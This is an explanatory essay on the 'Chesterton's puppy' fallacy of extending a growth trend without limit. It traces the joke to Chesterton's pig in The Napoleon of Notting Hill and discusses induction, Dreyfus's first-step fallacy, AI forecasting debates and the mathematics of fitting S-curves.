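# Chesterton's Puppy and the Fallacy of Extending a Trend Without Limit

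## What did Chesterton write, and what is the puppy argument?

The puppy argument is a joke about forecasting. A puppy doubles in weight in a month, and its owner assumes that it will keep doubling every month and works out when it will outweigh an elephant. People use the joke against anyone who expects a current trend to continue without end, lately often against forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). It is called Chesterton's puppy after the English novelist and journalist G. K. Chesterton (1874–1936), who ridiculed the forecasters of his day with a similar example about a pig.

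Suppose that a puppy weighs 5 kg at the age of two months and doubles in weight every month. It weighs 10 kg at three months, 20 kg at four and 40 kg at five, the weight of a large dog. It weighs 1,280 kg at ten months and 5,120 kg on its first birthday. About a week later it passes 6,000 kg, the weight of a big elephant. If the doubling continues, it outweighs the Earth shortly before it turns seven. A real dog of this build levels off near 30 kg, which the imaginary one passes before it is five months old.

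The monthly doubling is a trend, a regular change in a measured quantity over a stated period. The owner extrapolates by fitting a curve to the weights he has recorded and extending it to dates for which he has none. His curve shows exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, in this case 100% a month. Such growth has a constant doubling time (the time the quantity takes to double), so the dog would take a month to double its weight whether it started at 5 kg or 5 tonnes. At the age of t months, the imaginary dog weighs 5 × 2^(t − 2) kilograms.

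Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) more plainly describes an exponential number as one that "keeps going up faster". That is true, but it also describes the distance a stone falls from a tower, which has no constant doubling time. When something grows by a constant percentage, most of the growth comes at the very end. The physicist Albert Bartlett used to illustrate this with bacteria that double in a bottle, an example that Toback's *The AI Bottle* (2026) applies to computing. The bottle is full at noon but looks 97% empty five minutes earlier. This follows if the bacteria double once a minute, since five halvings leave one thirty-second of the bottle full, or about 3%.

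Bacteria in a bottle stop multiplying when they run out of room, and puppies stop growing when they reach adult size. Growth like this follows an S-curve, whose standard form is the logistic curve. The growth is almost exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The puppy's owner has mistaken the first part of an S-curve for exponential growth that never slows.

### Cheat the Prophet

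The puppy joke comes from *Introductory Remarks on the Art of Prophecy*, the opening chapter of Chesterton's novel *The Napoleon of Notting Hill* (1904). The novel is set eighty years after its publication, and Chesterton had to explain why its future London has no marvels. His explanation is a game called "Cheat the Prophet", in which mankind listens respectfully while clever men describe the next generation, waits until they are dead, buries them nicely, and then does something else.

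By the start of the twentieth century, Chesterton continues, the game had become hard to play, because there were so many prophets that almost anything a person did might fulfil some prophecy. The prophets all took something that was plainly happening and said that "it would go on more and more until something extraordinary happened". Very often they added that the extraordinary thing had already happened in some odd place, and that this was a sign of the times.

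Chesterton takes several real public figures of his day and gives each an invented disciple who carries the master's idea further. The novelist H. G. Wells thought science would take charge of the future. The motor-car was quicker than the coach, so something would be quicker than the motor-car, and so on for ever. His disciple Dr. Quilp wants to send a man round the world so fast that he can hold a conversation in a village by saying one word on each lap. An elderly major tries it, and from another star he looks like a ring of Saturn made of white whiskers and tweed. Tolstoy said the world was growing more merciful, so a Mr. Mick gives up meat, then condemns vegetarianism too and foretells a humanity that lives on salt, until a pamphlet arrives from Oregon titled "Why should Salt suffer?" The socialist reformer Sidney Webb foresaw ever more order and neatness, and his friend Fipps goes mad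 and runs about the country with an axe, lopping trees that have more branches on one side than on the other.

Chesterton makes an argument in the farce through prophets who contradict one another. Wells and his successors expect ever greater speed, while Edward Carpenter, who preached a return to nature, has a disciple who puts city men out to graze. Tolstoy sees mercy spreading, but Cecil Rhodes, the imperialist, sees a gulf opening between those inside the British Empire and those outside it. All of these tendencies had some reality in 1904, but they could not all have continued without limit. Someone who reasons only from the fact that a thing is "going strong" cannot choose among them.

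Dr. Pellkins, another invented character, then states the method in general terms. He says that when we see a pig larger than the rest of its litter, we know that "it will some day be larger than an elephant", and that when we see weeds thickening in a garden, we know they must outgrow the chimney-pots and swallow the house. In the same way, he says, when any power in human politics has been considerably active for any period, we know that "it will go on until it reaches to the sky".

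The predictions in Chesterton's examples fail for different reasons. The pig stops growing naturally, without anyone intervening. Pellkins has the weeds bury the house "in spite of all our efforts", but in an ordinary garden those efforts are most of the reason weeds stay below the chimney. In politics, the limit may come entirely from what people decide to do. Chesterton emphasizes this at the end of the chapter, where the wise men die still guessing and the people, who have known all along that they were playing a game, do what they like. His objection to the prophets therefore rests on human choice as well as natural limits. Choice doesn't set a fixed limit because people, unlike the pig, can hear a forecast and set out to defeat it. They can also set out to make it come true, which Chesterton leaves out.

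Chesterton also makes a forecast of his own, that London in eighty years' time is "almost exactly like what it is now", though it would be unfair to hold a comic novelist to it. By 1984 airliners had long been faster than the motor-car, and astronauts circled the Earth about every ninety minutes, which is slow by Dr. Quilp's standards but very fast by those of 1904. Wells's trend continued for decades after Chesterton made fun of it. The satire is effective against the claim that a trend will continue "for ever", but it doesn't help anyone work out how long the trend will last.

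In *What's Wrong with the World* (1910), Chesterton objected to the opposite habit of giving human affairs a natural lifespan. He complained of people who talk about "young nations" and "dying nations", and wrote that saying Canada should soon produce a literature is like saying Canada must soon grow a moustache. He found the same fallacy in those who see a nation's possessions increase and infer that its wisdom is increasing too. His objection applies to some users of the puppy argument as much as to the prophets. Anyone who argues that an industry must stop growing because a dog does is treating a human undertaking as an animal with a natural adult size, and Chesterton thought that with such comparisons "we begin to think wildly".

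Chesterton also projected trends himself. In *Some General Ideas*, the first part of his book *The Outline of Sanity* (1926), he observes that trade is moving towards ever bigger combinations and concludes that it is heading for monopoly. Two years later he remarked in his own paper, *G.K.'s Weekly*, that people no longer marvelled at trains or telephones, and that if the process went a step further they would not marvel at television either. This is a good extrapolation, and it extends the trend by only one step, unlike Pellkins, who extends his to the sky. *The Problems with Progress*, from the Society of Gilbert Keith Chesterton, reprints the remark.

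Chesterton meant his prophecy of monopoly as a warning, and he believed that people could still act on it. Later in *The Outline of Sanity* he imagines a man who drives to a remote corner of the country, finds that he belongs there, and breaks up his car with a large hammer to make kitchen utensils and garden tools. Chesterton did not want to ban the car. Earlier in the book he writes that we need not exclude every modern machine from "our social garden", where, unlike in Dr. Pellkins's garden, somebody decides what grows.

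### A pig and no puppy

The chapter on prophecy has a pig rather than a puppy, and nobody seems to have found the puppy in Chesterton's other writings. He wrote thousands of newspaper columns, so it may yet turn up, but for now the attribution is unconfirmed. Someone retelling the argument may have changed the pig to a puppy and kept the elephant, but that is a guess.

The pig and puppy examples differ slightly. Pellkins knows only that his pig is bigger than its litter-mates on the day he looks at it. Without a second weighing, he strictly speaking has no growth trend to extend. The puppy's owner has measured real growth but then extends it too far. The puppy therefore better represents a modern forecaster with a chart, and the argument is harder to answer because the data are sound.

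The quotation website Bible Portal attributes the sentence about the pig to Chesterton without mentioning Dr. Pellkins, the foolish character who says it, so readers could mistake it for Chesterton's own opinion. *Science Fiction*, a column in the National Catholic Register, uses the passage as Chesterton meant it, to criticize novelists who find something in the headlines and imagine it expanding to infinity.

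A more elaborate misleading source is *G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published on Slate Star Codex on 1 April 2017. The essay is a pastiche, so it is not evidence of what Chesterton thought, but Alexander presented it as an undiscovered manuscript that a reader had found in an Oxford library, and at least one commenter believed him until halfway through. It contains no puppy or other joke about growth, and it argues in the opposite direction. It defends people who expect superhuman thinking machines against the critic Maciej Ceglowski, who had compared such machines to a genie from folklore. The fictional Chesterton replies that fairy tales have a way of coming true. Alexander admitted in the comments that the real Chesterton "would have been totally against all of this", but another commenter was less sure, since several of the arguments resembled ones that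 Chesterton had made.

### Relatives of the joke

Mark Twain made a similar joke two decades before Chesterton. In *Life on the Mississippi* (1883), he notes that the lower river had become 242 miles shorter in 176 years, or about a mile and a third a year, as the water cut through the necks of its bends. Twain extends this rate back a million years and gets a river more than a million miles long, sticking out over the Gulf of Mexico. He then extends it forward 742 years and gets a river less than two miles long, with the streets of Cairo, Illinois, joined to those of New Orleans. His river shortens by the same amount each year, so his example shows that even a linear trend becomes absurd when extended far enough. The river's length has a lower limit, the straight-line distance between its two ends, whereas the puppy's size has an upper limit.

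On 16 March 2006, *The Economist* published a forecast of the number of blades on a razor. The second blade came some seventy years after King Gillette's safety razor, and later ones followed faster and faster, up to five. Improbable Research's *Infinitesimal razor blades* (2006) quotes the forecast, which has two versions. If the number of blades follows a power law, rising as a fixed power of the time elapsed, the 14-bladed razor arrives in 2100. If it follows a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, "blade hyperdrive" is only a few years off, in the words of the fuller text at *The Economist has a look at shaving*. The same five data points thus supported two dates most of a century apart, and the earlier one has passed without the predicted surge in blades.

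People could already name limits to adding razor blades at the time. Michele Szynal, a spokeswoman for Gillette, told *The Economist* that each added blade makes a razor heavier and bigger, so the firm must find thinner blades and set them closer together. Bruce Katz, a dermatologist, told ABC News' *Are Five Blades Better Than Four?* that his patients noticed no difference between five blades and three or four, which suggests that customers would lose interest before the engineers ran out of room. Szynal denied that five blades was the limit. Those who mocked the trend also had some reason for caution, since one of their jokes had come true. Gizmodo's *Moore's Law for Razor Blades*, whose title alludes to the steady doubling of transistors on a computer chip, recalls that the satirical newspaper *The Onion* had joked about a five-bladed razor the year before Gillette announced one.

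The closest parallel to the puppy argument is a joke about a baby's growth. Its premise is true, since many babies have doubled their birth weight by the age of four months, according to KidsHealth, a medical website for parents. *How to predict AI wrong* (2024), a column about forecasting, discusses the version that people use to dismiss AI trend lines, in which the baby will weigh 7.5 trillion pounds. A baby of a little under 7 pounds would reach that weight if it doubled every three months until its tenth birthday, forty doublings in all. If it doubled every four months instead, it would double only thirty times and weigh about 7 billion pounds, roughly a thousand times less. The column contrasts the joke with the opposite mistake by the International Energy Agency, whose forecasters were so bad at guessing when the growth of solar power would level out that a straight trend line would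 have served them better.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, calls the error the "trillion pound baby fallacy". He found a perfect example in the expectation that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would have revenue of $2 trillion in 2030. A forum post, *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, responds to scepticism about such forecasts by pointing out that Anthropic tripled its revenue in a single quarter in early 2026. Four such quarters would multiply revenue by about eighty. The post agrees that it would be stupid to project that rate over the rest of the year, and asks instead how long revenue might keep growing tenfold a year.

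Both sides agree that babies stop growing. Alexander, the author of the Chesterton pastiche, grants in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but adds that it need not do so just when somebody is analysing it. A participant in the discussion at *All exponentials are eventually S-curves* asks anyone who uses this fact to give a principled reason for expecting the limit at a particular height or by a particular time, as the puppy's owner could have done by looking up the breed.

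## Where does the reasoning go wrong?

The puppy's owner relies on a true premise and a false one, and he states only the true one. Written out in full, his argument runs:

1. The puppy has doubled in weight every month so far.
2. The causes of this growth will go on working in the same way at every size.
3. Therefore the puppy will pass any weight one cares to name, an elephant's included.

Suppose the owner has weighed the puppy three times, most recently at four months and 20 kg. Those weighings support the first premise but not the second, which concerns animals of 200 kg and 2 tonnes. Weighing the puppy every morning would show him much more exactly how it grew between 5 and 20 kg, but nothing more about what happens at 200 kg. The second premise is false for dogs. A young dog grows because the cartilage near the ends of its bones is still growing, and it stops at maturity, when that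 cartilage turns to bone. The owner assumed otherwise when he chose a curve with a constant doubling time, probably without noticing.

Propaganda Critic's *Unwarranted Extrapolation* quotes an example from the American economist Stuart Chase's 1956 guide to fallacies. A driver in Vermont passes three gas stations per mile on the road to Montreal and concludes that there must be plenty of gas all the way to the North Pole. His count is right, but gas stations depend on traffic, which thins out long before the Pole. Chase also noted that such arguments do well in a debate because the opponent has to disprove something that hasn't happened yet. The website adds looser examples of its own, such as the claim that limits on automatic weapons will end in a police state, where even the first premise is missing because nobody has measured anything.

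A rule can hold almost perfectly wherever people have checked it and still fail further out. In *Following an idea to its logical conclusion*, the mathematician John Cook keeps doubling the length of a football field. On a flat Earth, each doubling would always double the area. After fifteen doublings, a 100-yard field is about 3,000 km long. If it starts at the equator and its long sides run due north, they are about a tenth closer together at the far end than at the start. Two more doublings would take them past the North Pole, where they meet. Cook also describes a drug whose effect rises in a straight line between 10 and 100 milligrams, and he would not be surprised to see the line bend before 200. Flat geometry works far beyond the length of a football field, but the drug's straight line may fail before the dose reaches twice the largest one tested. One has to know something about the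 Earth and about drugs to predict how far each rule will hold.

### Three conclusions

Someone who sees a trend may conclude that it will continue for a while, that it will reach a specific level by a specific date, or that it will eventually pass every level.

People rely on the mildest of these all the time. A participant in *All exponentials are eventually S-curves* compares it to working out where a baseball will land. The calculation treats gravity as constant although gravity weakens with height, which is fine because the ball doesn't go high enough for the difference to matter. But the participant then noticed that a baseball falls back to where the approximation is good, whereas an exponential curve quickly leaves the range where it holds. If a quantity stands at x and doubles every d months, it reaches a level L after d × log₂(L/x) months. Raising L a thousandfold adds only about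 ten doublings, so "for a while" can't mean very many doublings. The imaginary puppy, doubling monthly, would go from 20 kg to 20 tonnes in ten months.

A threshold claim, which names a level and a date, needs the second premise to hold only up to that level. At four months, the owner could use the same data and the same curve to predict that his dog will pass 25 kg or that it will reach 40 kg. The first prediction is right, though the date may be some weeks out, and the second is wrong, because the adult dog will weigh about 30 kg.

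The unlimited claim, that the trend will pass every level, requires the second premise to hold without restriction. The historian Henry Adams came close to making this claim at about the time Chesterton was mocking the prophets. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini recount how Adams started from the doubling of coal output, arrived at a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, and later extended it to thought. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". Fisher and Severini find the same assumption of indefinite exponential growth in *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

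Taken literally, the puppy's owner makes a threshold claim, since he names a weight of 6,000 kg and a date soon after the first birthday. We can reject it because we know roughly how big dogs get. That knowledge doesn't apply to other trends, so when people use the joke against one, they can only argue that nothing grows for ever. This is a good reply to Adams, but it doesn't refute a forecast of a finite level, such as $2 trillion in revenue for Anthropic in 2030, which Gary Marcus compared to a trillion-pound baby. No company has ever taken that much in a year, but that doesn't show that none can. Whether the forecast is reasonable depends on things like customers, prices and computing capacity, and the comparison with a baby gives no information about those.

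### Why the puppy is an easy case

We can tell without the puppy's growth chart that it won't outweigh an elephant, because countless dogs have grown up and very few have passed 100 kg. Forecasters call such a set of similar past cases a reference class. Dogs are an unusually good one because they resemble one another and a great many have already finished growing.

A new technology has no fully grown examples to show where its growth will stop. A forecaster can compare it with older technologies, but the answer depends on which ones they count as similar. Theodore Modis, the sceptic Fisher and Severini discuss at most length, draws his class very widely. He holds that anything subject to competition follows an S-curve, and he often uses animal populations as his analogy. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of internet use and got a ceiling of about 72% of the population. In the United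 States the figure is now around 92%. Modis had offered his number as notional, so the miss shouldn't count heavily against him. Still, this was a favourable case for the method, because a share of the population cannot exceed 100%. Modis was right that growth had to level off, but knowing that did not tell him where it would.

Technologies also differ from dogs in that a new one can take over when an old one stops improving. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s, agrees that each technology levels off, but argues that its successor then starts a new and steeper S-curve, so the total keeps growing exponentially. This is a serious answer to the puppy argument as long as successors keep arriving. But Kurzweil extends the pattern until intelligence has spread through the universe, so he has to replace the owner's second premise with a similar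 one, that successors will always arrive.

Without a good reference class, a forecaster can try to estimate the ceiling from the causes of growth. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an epidemic, which one can forecast from how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover, and how many people can catch it. The last number limits the total, however steep the early curve looks. Similarly, an engineer could have calculated that ramjet aircraft would reach a maximum speed of around 3,500 km/h. The essay concedes that forecasters understand only some of the causes of AI progress. They know what data centres cost, but not why models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data (the "scaling laws"), or whether this will continue. This partial knowledge leaves a wide range of possible ceilings, which a forecaster hides by reporting only one curve, whether exponential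 or S-shaped.

### The reverse error

People who have learned the lesson of the puppy often make the opposite mistake:

1. No exponential growth lasts for ever.
2. Therefore this growth will stop soon, or at any rate below the level that matters.

The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow without the further assumption that the ceiling is close to the present value or below the level that matters. People usually disagree about that assumption.

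An elephant calf weighs about 100 kg at birth. Like the puppy, it cannot grow forever, but it still reaches several tonnes. Someone who had never seen a full-grown animal could not tell which of the two would end up larger just from knowing that both must stop growing.

The same test can be done with numbers. If a quantity follows a logistic curve with ceiling K and doubled every year while it was small, the time it takes to grow from its present value x to a target L below K, such as 10x, is log₂[(L/x) × (K − x)/(K − L)] years. The first factor gives the time under exponential growth, and the second adds the delay that the ceiling causes.

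| Ceiling, as a multiple of the present value | Time to reach ten times the present value |
|---|---|
| 2 | Never |
| 11 | 6 years 8 months |
| 20 | 4 years 3 months |
| 1,000 | 3 years 4 months |
| No ceiling (exponential growth) | 3 years 4 months |

Growth ends in each of the first four rows, as the reverse argument requires. If the ceiling is twice the present value, the sceptic is right and the threshold claim is false. But if the ceiling is a thousand times the present value, the quantity still reaches the threshold, about five days later than it would under pure exponential growth.

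Forecasters do make this mistake. Astral Codex Ten describes United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. Birth rates cannot fall below zero, so every decline must eventually flatten out. The UN's forecasters repeatedly projected that the flattening was about to begin, but the rates kept falling. One contributor to *All exponentials are eventually S-curves* thinks that people who draw S-curves tend to place the present halfway along the curve, when it may be only 1% of the way along.

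The post that started that discussion makes a fair point in reply: leaving the end of growth out of a model is also an error, and a costly one for an investor who never considered that the market might crash. It recommends that forecasters guess at a ceiling, with a wide range, rather than draw a line that goes up forever. This is good advice for both sides, but they still have to find the missing premise themselves.

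In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who say that AI will never reach some frightening level. He argues that they should have a model of what drives progress, or else explain why their ignorance should favour an early stop. His own side seems to share the burden, because predicting that a trend will reach some level assumes that the ceiling is above it, just as denying this assumes that the ceiling is below it or that growth will be too slow to get there in time. A sceptic in the S-curve discussion has bet $250 against the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that the length of the tasks AI can do will grow more slowly than exponentially. The sceptic claims to have a long list of concrete reasons for expecting this, and says that fitting an S-curve is not one of them. Concrete reasons are the right kind of support for such a prediction, though these may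 turn out to be bad ones.

### Hume, Goodman and Chesterton on induction

The owner's difficulty is a special case of an old problem about induction, the inference from what we have observed to what we have not. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), Hume observes that eating bread yesterday taught him only about that bread at that time. To conclude that the next loaf will nourish him, he has to suppose that the future will be "conformable to the past". Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this supposition the Uniformity Principle and sets out Hume's argument that nobody can prove it. A proof by pure reasoning would have to show that a change in the course of nature is contradictory, but it isn't, since we can conceive of trees that flourish in December and decay in June. A proof from experience would assume that past experience is a guide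 to the future, which is what it was meant to prove.

The puppy's owner assumes that the future will resemble the past, but so does a vet who says that the puppy will stop at 30 kg because other dogs of the breed have. The joke against extrapolation also relies on an extrapolation, but a good one, because it draws on many dogs. Hume remarks that we come to rely firmly on a regularity only after a long course of uniform experiments. The vet has had thousands, while the owner has had only one, which is unfinished. Bertrand Russell, in *Principle of induction*, describes science as a search for uniformities to which we know of no exceptions, and every adult dog is an exception to monthly doubling.

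The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a further difficulty. Even if the future will resemble the past, one still has to say in what respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains his invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that the next emerald dug up after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

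The owner's three weighings also fit more than one rule. "It doubles every month" fits them, and so does "it doubles every month up to 20 kg and then levels off at 30". The second rule looks almost as contrived as grue, but it is closer to how dogs grow. Goodman's solution was to prefer the terms that people have used more often in past predictions, which he called better entrenched. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue", and among dog breeders "adult weight" is presumably better entrenched than "monthly doubling". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he also allowed for ties, in which two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence and neither has the better-entrenched terms. He called such hypotheses nonprojectible. Forecasters have long used both exponential curves and S-curves, so someone who has only the early data on a new technology may well face such a tie.

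In *The Logic of Elfland*, an excerpt from *Orthodoxy* (1908), Chesterton uses fairy tales to question induction. He accepts necessity in logic and arithmetic. If the Ugly Sisters are older than Cinderella, she must be younger than they are. But he finds no laws in nature, "only weird repetitions", and thinks it more honest to say that a tree bears fruit because it is a magic tree. He writes that we bet on the ordinary course of things rather than count on it. Martin Gardner, who reprinted the passage in an anthology of science essays, points out that Hume and others had made the same argument.

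Chesterton would presumably have disliked the names "Law of Acceleration" (Adams) and "Law of Accelerating Returns" (Kurzweil), since he objects even to the word "tendency". But his argument is just as awkward for people who cite the pig. If it is magic that an egg turns into a chicken, it is also magic that a pig stops growing at its usual size. That leaves only betting on what will happen, and a threshold claim is easy to bet on because a person can put odds on a level and a date.

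### The first-step fallacy

The points above concern whether a curve will keep rising. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI research, argued instead that even a curve that keeps rising may not lead to the goal. For example, a dog that grew to 6,000 kg would weigh as much as an elephant but would not have become one.

Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a RAND Corporation paper, attributed the optimism of his day to programmers' early successes with simple forms of intelligent behaviour and their belief that all intelligent activities differ only in complexity. If that belief is wrong, programs can solve more and more simple problems for decades without coming any nearer to general intelligence. Dreyfus later called this the first-step fallacy, a phrase he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2022) put it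 first among four fallacies in a lecture on why AI is harder than people think, quoting his description of the mistaken belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI".

Discover Magazine credits Dreyfus with a comparison to someone who called the first monkey's climb up a tree progress towards landing on the Moon. The comparison mixes two complaints, that a trend will stop and that continuing it would not produce the predicted result. A tree has a top, which is the same problem as the pig's, but a tall enough tree would get the monkey to the Moon. The dog without a trunk is a clearer example of the second complaint, because no amount of extra weight would give it one.

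The AI researcher Seymour Papert of MIT published an early reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), in which he treated the empirical parts of Dreyfus's case separately from the a priori ones. That distinction matters more now, because an observation that progress has stalled can go out of date, as Dreyfus's 1965 observation has.

The modern reply is that some recent advances are steps towards general intelligence. In a forum discussion of Mitchell's paper, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo grants that people underestimate the gap between a game such as StarCraft, where a program can practise almost without limit, and tasks for which there is little data. But he thinks it is misguided to deny that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was such a step, because it could pick up a new task from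 a few examples. Unlike a chess program, which gets better only at chess, GPT-3 had a little of the flexibility that the critics said was missing, and later language models have much more of it.

Another reply, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, accepts that the fallacy is real and tries to put numbers on the steps. It argues that if a chess program has 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 has 1%, then GPT-3 is closer to 100% (a factor of 100) than to the chess program (a factor of 1,000). The arithmetic is right, but the percentages are guesses, and placing chess, GPT-3 and a human being on one scale already assumes the continuum that Dreyfus denied. Ngo's reply is better because it points to something GPT-3 could do.

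Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligent machines, separates the two doubts. According to Fisher and Severini, he set two conditions for technology to carry humanity beyond its present form, that current trends continue and that superintelligence is possible. He thought both would probably hold but neither was guaranteed. The puppy argument challenges the first condition. Dreyfus's argument bears on the second, and on any forecast based on a proxy for the thing being predicted. It doesn't apply to a forecast of revenue or a dog's weight, where the forecaster measures the thing he wants to predict.

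## Can the early part of a growth curve show where it will end?

A forecaster who has no full-grown examples to go by can, in principle, estimate the ceiling from the early measurements themselves. Growth towards a ceiling slows before it stops, so the amount of slowing so far should show how much room is left. But the slowing is so small at first that ordinary measurement errors are enough to hide it.

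### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

A quantity that grows exponentially at a rate r has the value E = A × e^(rt) at time t, where A is its value at time zero and e is about 2.718. A logistic quantity L grows in proportion to its size and also to the share of the ceiling K that is still free:

growth of L per unit of time = r × L × (1 − L/K)

When L is far below K, the bracket is almost 1 and the growth is almost exponential. At the ceiling, the bracket is 0 and growth stops. The quantity gains most per unit of time at K/2, the inflection point.

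The two curves are easiest to compare through their reciprocals. Under exponential growth, 1/E shrinks at the rate r. Under logistic growth, the difference 1/L − 1/K shrinks at the same rate. If the two curves coincide at the very beginning, far below the ceiling, that difference is always equal to 1/E. Hence 1/L = 1/E + 1/K, which rearranges to:

L = E/(1 + E/K)

It follows that (E − L)/E = L/K, so the percentage by which the S-curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below.

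Suppose the exponential curve now stands at 5. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 stands at 4.76, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 at 4.98. They differ by less than 5%, and many measurements are no more accurate than that. By the time the exponential reaches 100, a little over four doublings later, the S-curves stand at 50 and 91, and they will end up a factor of ten apart. The British statistician Udny Yule made the same point in a 1925 address, writing that the early stages of a logistic curve are "sensibly the same" as growth in geometric progression. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) excerpts the address.

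### How far to trust a fitted ceiling

If measurements had no error, three points would be enough to find the whole S-curve, as Crozier notes in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*. For the curve with a ceiling of 100, three equally spaced measurements, taken when the exponential is at 1.25, 2.5 and 5, are about 1.235, 2.439 and 4.762. Solving the logistic equation for the ceiling with the unrounded values gives 100. If the last measurement is 1% too low, the answer is 54. If it is 1% too high, the answer is about 630, and if it is 2% too high, there is no ceiling, because the percentage growth rate then seems to be rising. Rounding the three measurements to two decimal places lowers the calculated ceiling to 72.

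Forecasters usually have more than three points, which makes the ceiling easier to estimate. For *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Debecker and Modis fitted some 35,000 curves to simulated logistic data with random errors added. If the data cover at least half the rise and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. But the halfway point of the rise is the inflection point, so a forecaster with that much data has already reached it. When the simulated data covered only the first fifth of the rise, a fit with a growth rate 10% lower could have a ceiling twice as high. Their later paper, *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (2020), remarks that predictions of the ceiling become more accurate but less interesting as more of the curve is known.

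Theodore Modis, whose S-curve for internet use levelled off too low, has fitted two or three logistic curves a day for more than twenty years. Modis (2007) warns in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling. To compensate, he fits the data several times, weighting the points differently each time, and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling "within reason". Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied to his critics that this was within the expected error.

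Modis also notes that a forecaster can fit an S-curve either to Microsoft's quarterly revenue or to its total revenue to date. The first fit assumes that the company will settle at a permanent level, and the second that it will eventually disappear like a fad. Modis says that the two forecasts are dramatically different. No fitting program can choose between them, so the forecaster has to decide beforehand whether Microsoft will last, which is much of what the forecaster wanted to learn from the curve.

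Debecker and Modis studied 25 countries where the first or main wave of confirmed COVID-19 cases seemed more than 95% over by mid-May 2020. For each country, they fitted one logistic curve to the cases up to the peak in daily cases and another to the whole wave. The first curve's ceiling was generally lower than the final total. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so fitting it only up to the peak implies that as many cases will come after the peak as before it, but in many of these countries cases fell more slowly than they had risen.

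Debecker and Modis attribute the difference to lockdowns and other measures that changed the growth rate partway through. They also suggest that flattening the curve probably increased the number of people infected. Their simulations don't support this, because the trade-off they found between growth rate and ceiling describes which curves fit the same noisy data. It gives no reason to think that slowing a disease makes more people catch it. In any case, second waves in the autumn took confirmed cases in most of the sample's European countries far past the ceilings of both fits.

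### The puppy's real curve

Puppies do not follow a logistic curve very closely. A better description is the Gompertz curve, named after the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz, who introduced it in 1825 to describe human mortality:

G = K × e^(−b × e^(−ct))

K is again the ceiling, b sets the starting size, and c sets the speed. The percentage growth rate is c × ln(K/G), so it falls steeply while the animal is small and more gently later. The inflection point comes at K/e, about 37% of the ceiling, rather than at half. A puppy that follows this curve therefore grows fastest quite early and takes a long time to put on its last few kilograms.

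A dog that weighs 5 kg at two months, like the one in the joke, might weigh 30 kg when fully grown. With c = 0.38 a month, a plausible value for a dog of this size, it would weigh 2.2 kg at one month, 8.8 kg at three, 13 kg at four, 25 kg at eight and 28.8 kg at one year. Its weight more than doubles in the second month but grows only 76% in the third and 47% in the fourth. The table shows what two owners would predict for it. The first assumes last month's percentage growth will continue. The second knows that growth levels off and draws a logistic curve through the last three monthly weights (counting the weight at birth).

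| Age at forecast | Weight at that age | First owner's forecast for 12 months | Second owner's forecast of adult weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 kg | about 20,000 kg | 8 kg |
| 4 months | 13 kg | about 290 kg | 20 kg |
| 8 months | 25 kg | 35 kg | 29 kg |

The first owner makes the mistake in the joke and predicts too high a weight. The second predicts too low a weight because he has chosen the wrong kind of S-curve. At two months he predicts an adult weight that his dog will pass within four weeks. Both forecasts are reasonable by eight months, but by then the dog has already reached five-sixths of its adult weight.

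A third owner who used the Gompertz curve and had perfect scales would forecast an adult weight of 30 kg, whatever the puppy's age. But if he misread the two-month weight by 100 g, his forecast from that weight would be 25 or 37 kg, depending on the direction of the error, so the parents' weights would be a better guide.

### Verhulst's ceilings

People have predicted ceilings for human populations since the early nineteenth century. Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that a population left to itself doubles every 25 years while its food supply grows only by equal steps, so that after 225 years the ratio of people to food would be 512 to 10. Yule complained that this kind of argument "tells us very little", because it shows that a population in a confined area cannot keep growing in geometric progression, but not how it does grow. The puppy joke likewise shows that the puppy cannot keep growing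 at its early rate, but not how it does grow.

*Pierre-François Verhulst et la loi logistique de la population* (Delmas, 2004) describes how the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst modelled the slowing of population growth. His teacher, the statistician Adolphe Quetelet, thought that obstacles to population growth act like air resistance on a moving body, but he never wrote down an equation. In 1838 Verhulst started from exponential growth and subtracted a braking term that depended on the size of the population. He tried four terms, found that they gave similar results, and kept the simplest, which is proportional to the square of the population. The result was the logistic equation, though he didn't call it "logistic" until a memoir of 1845.

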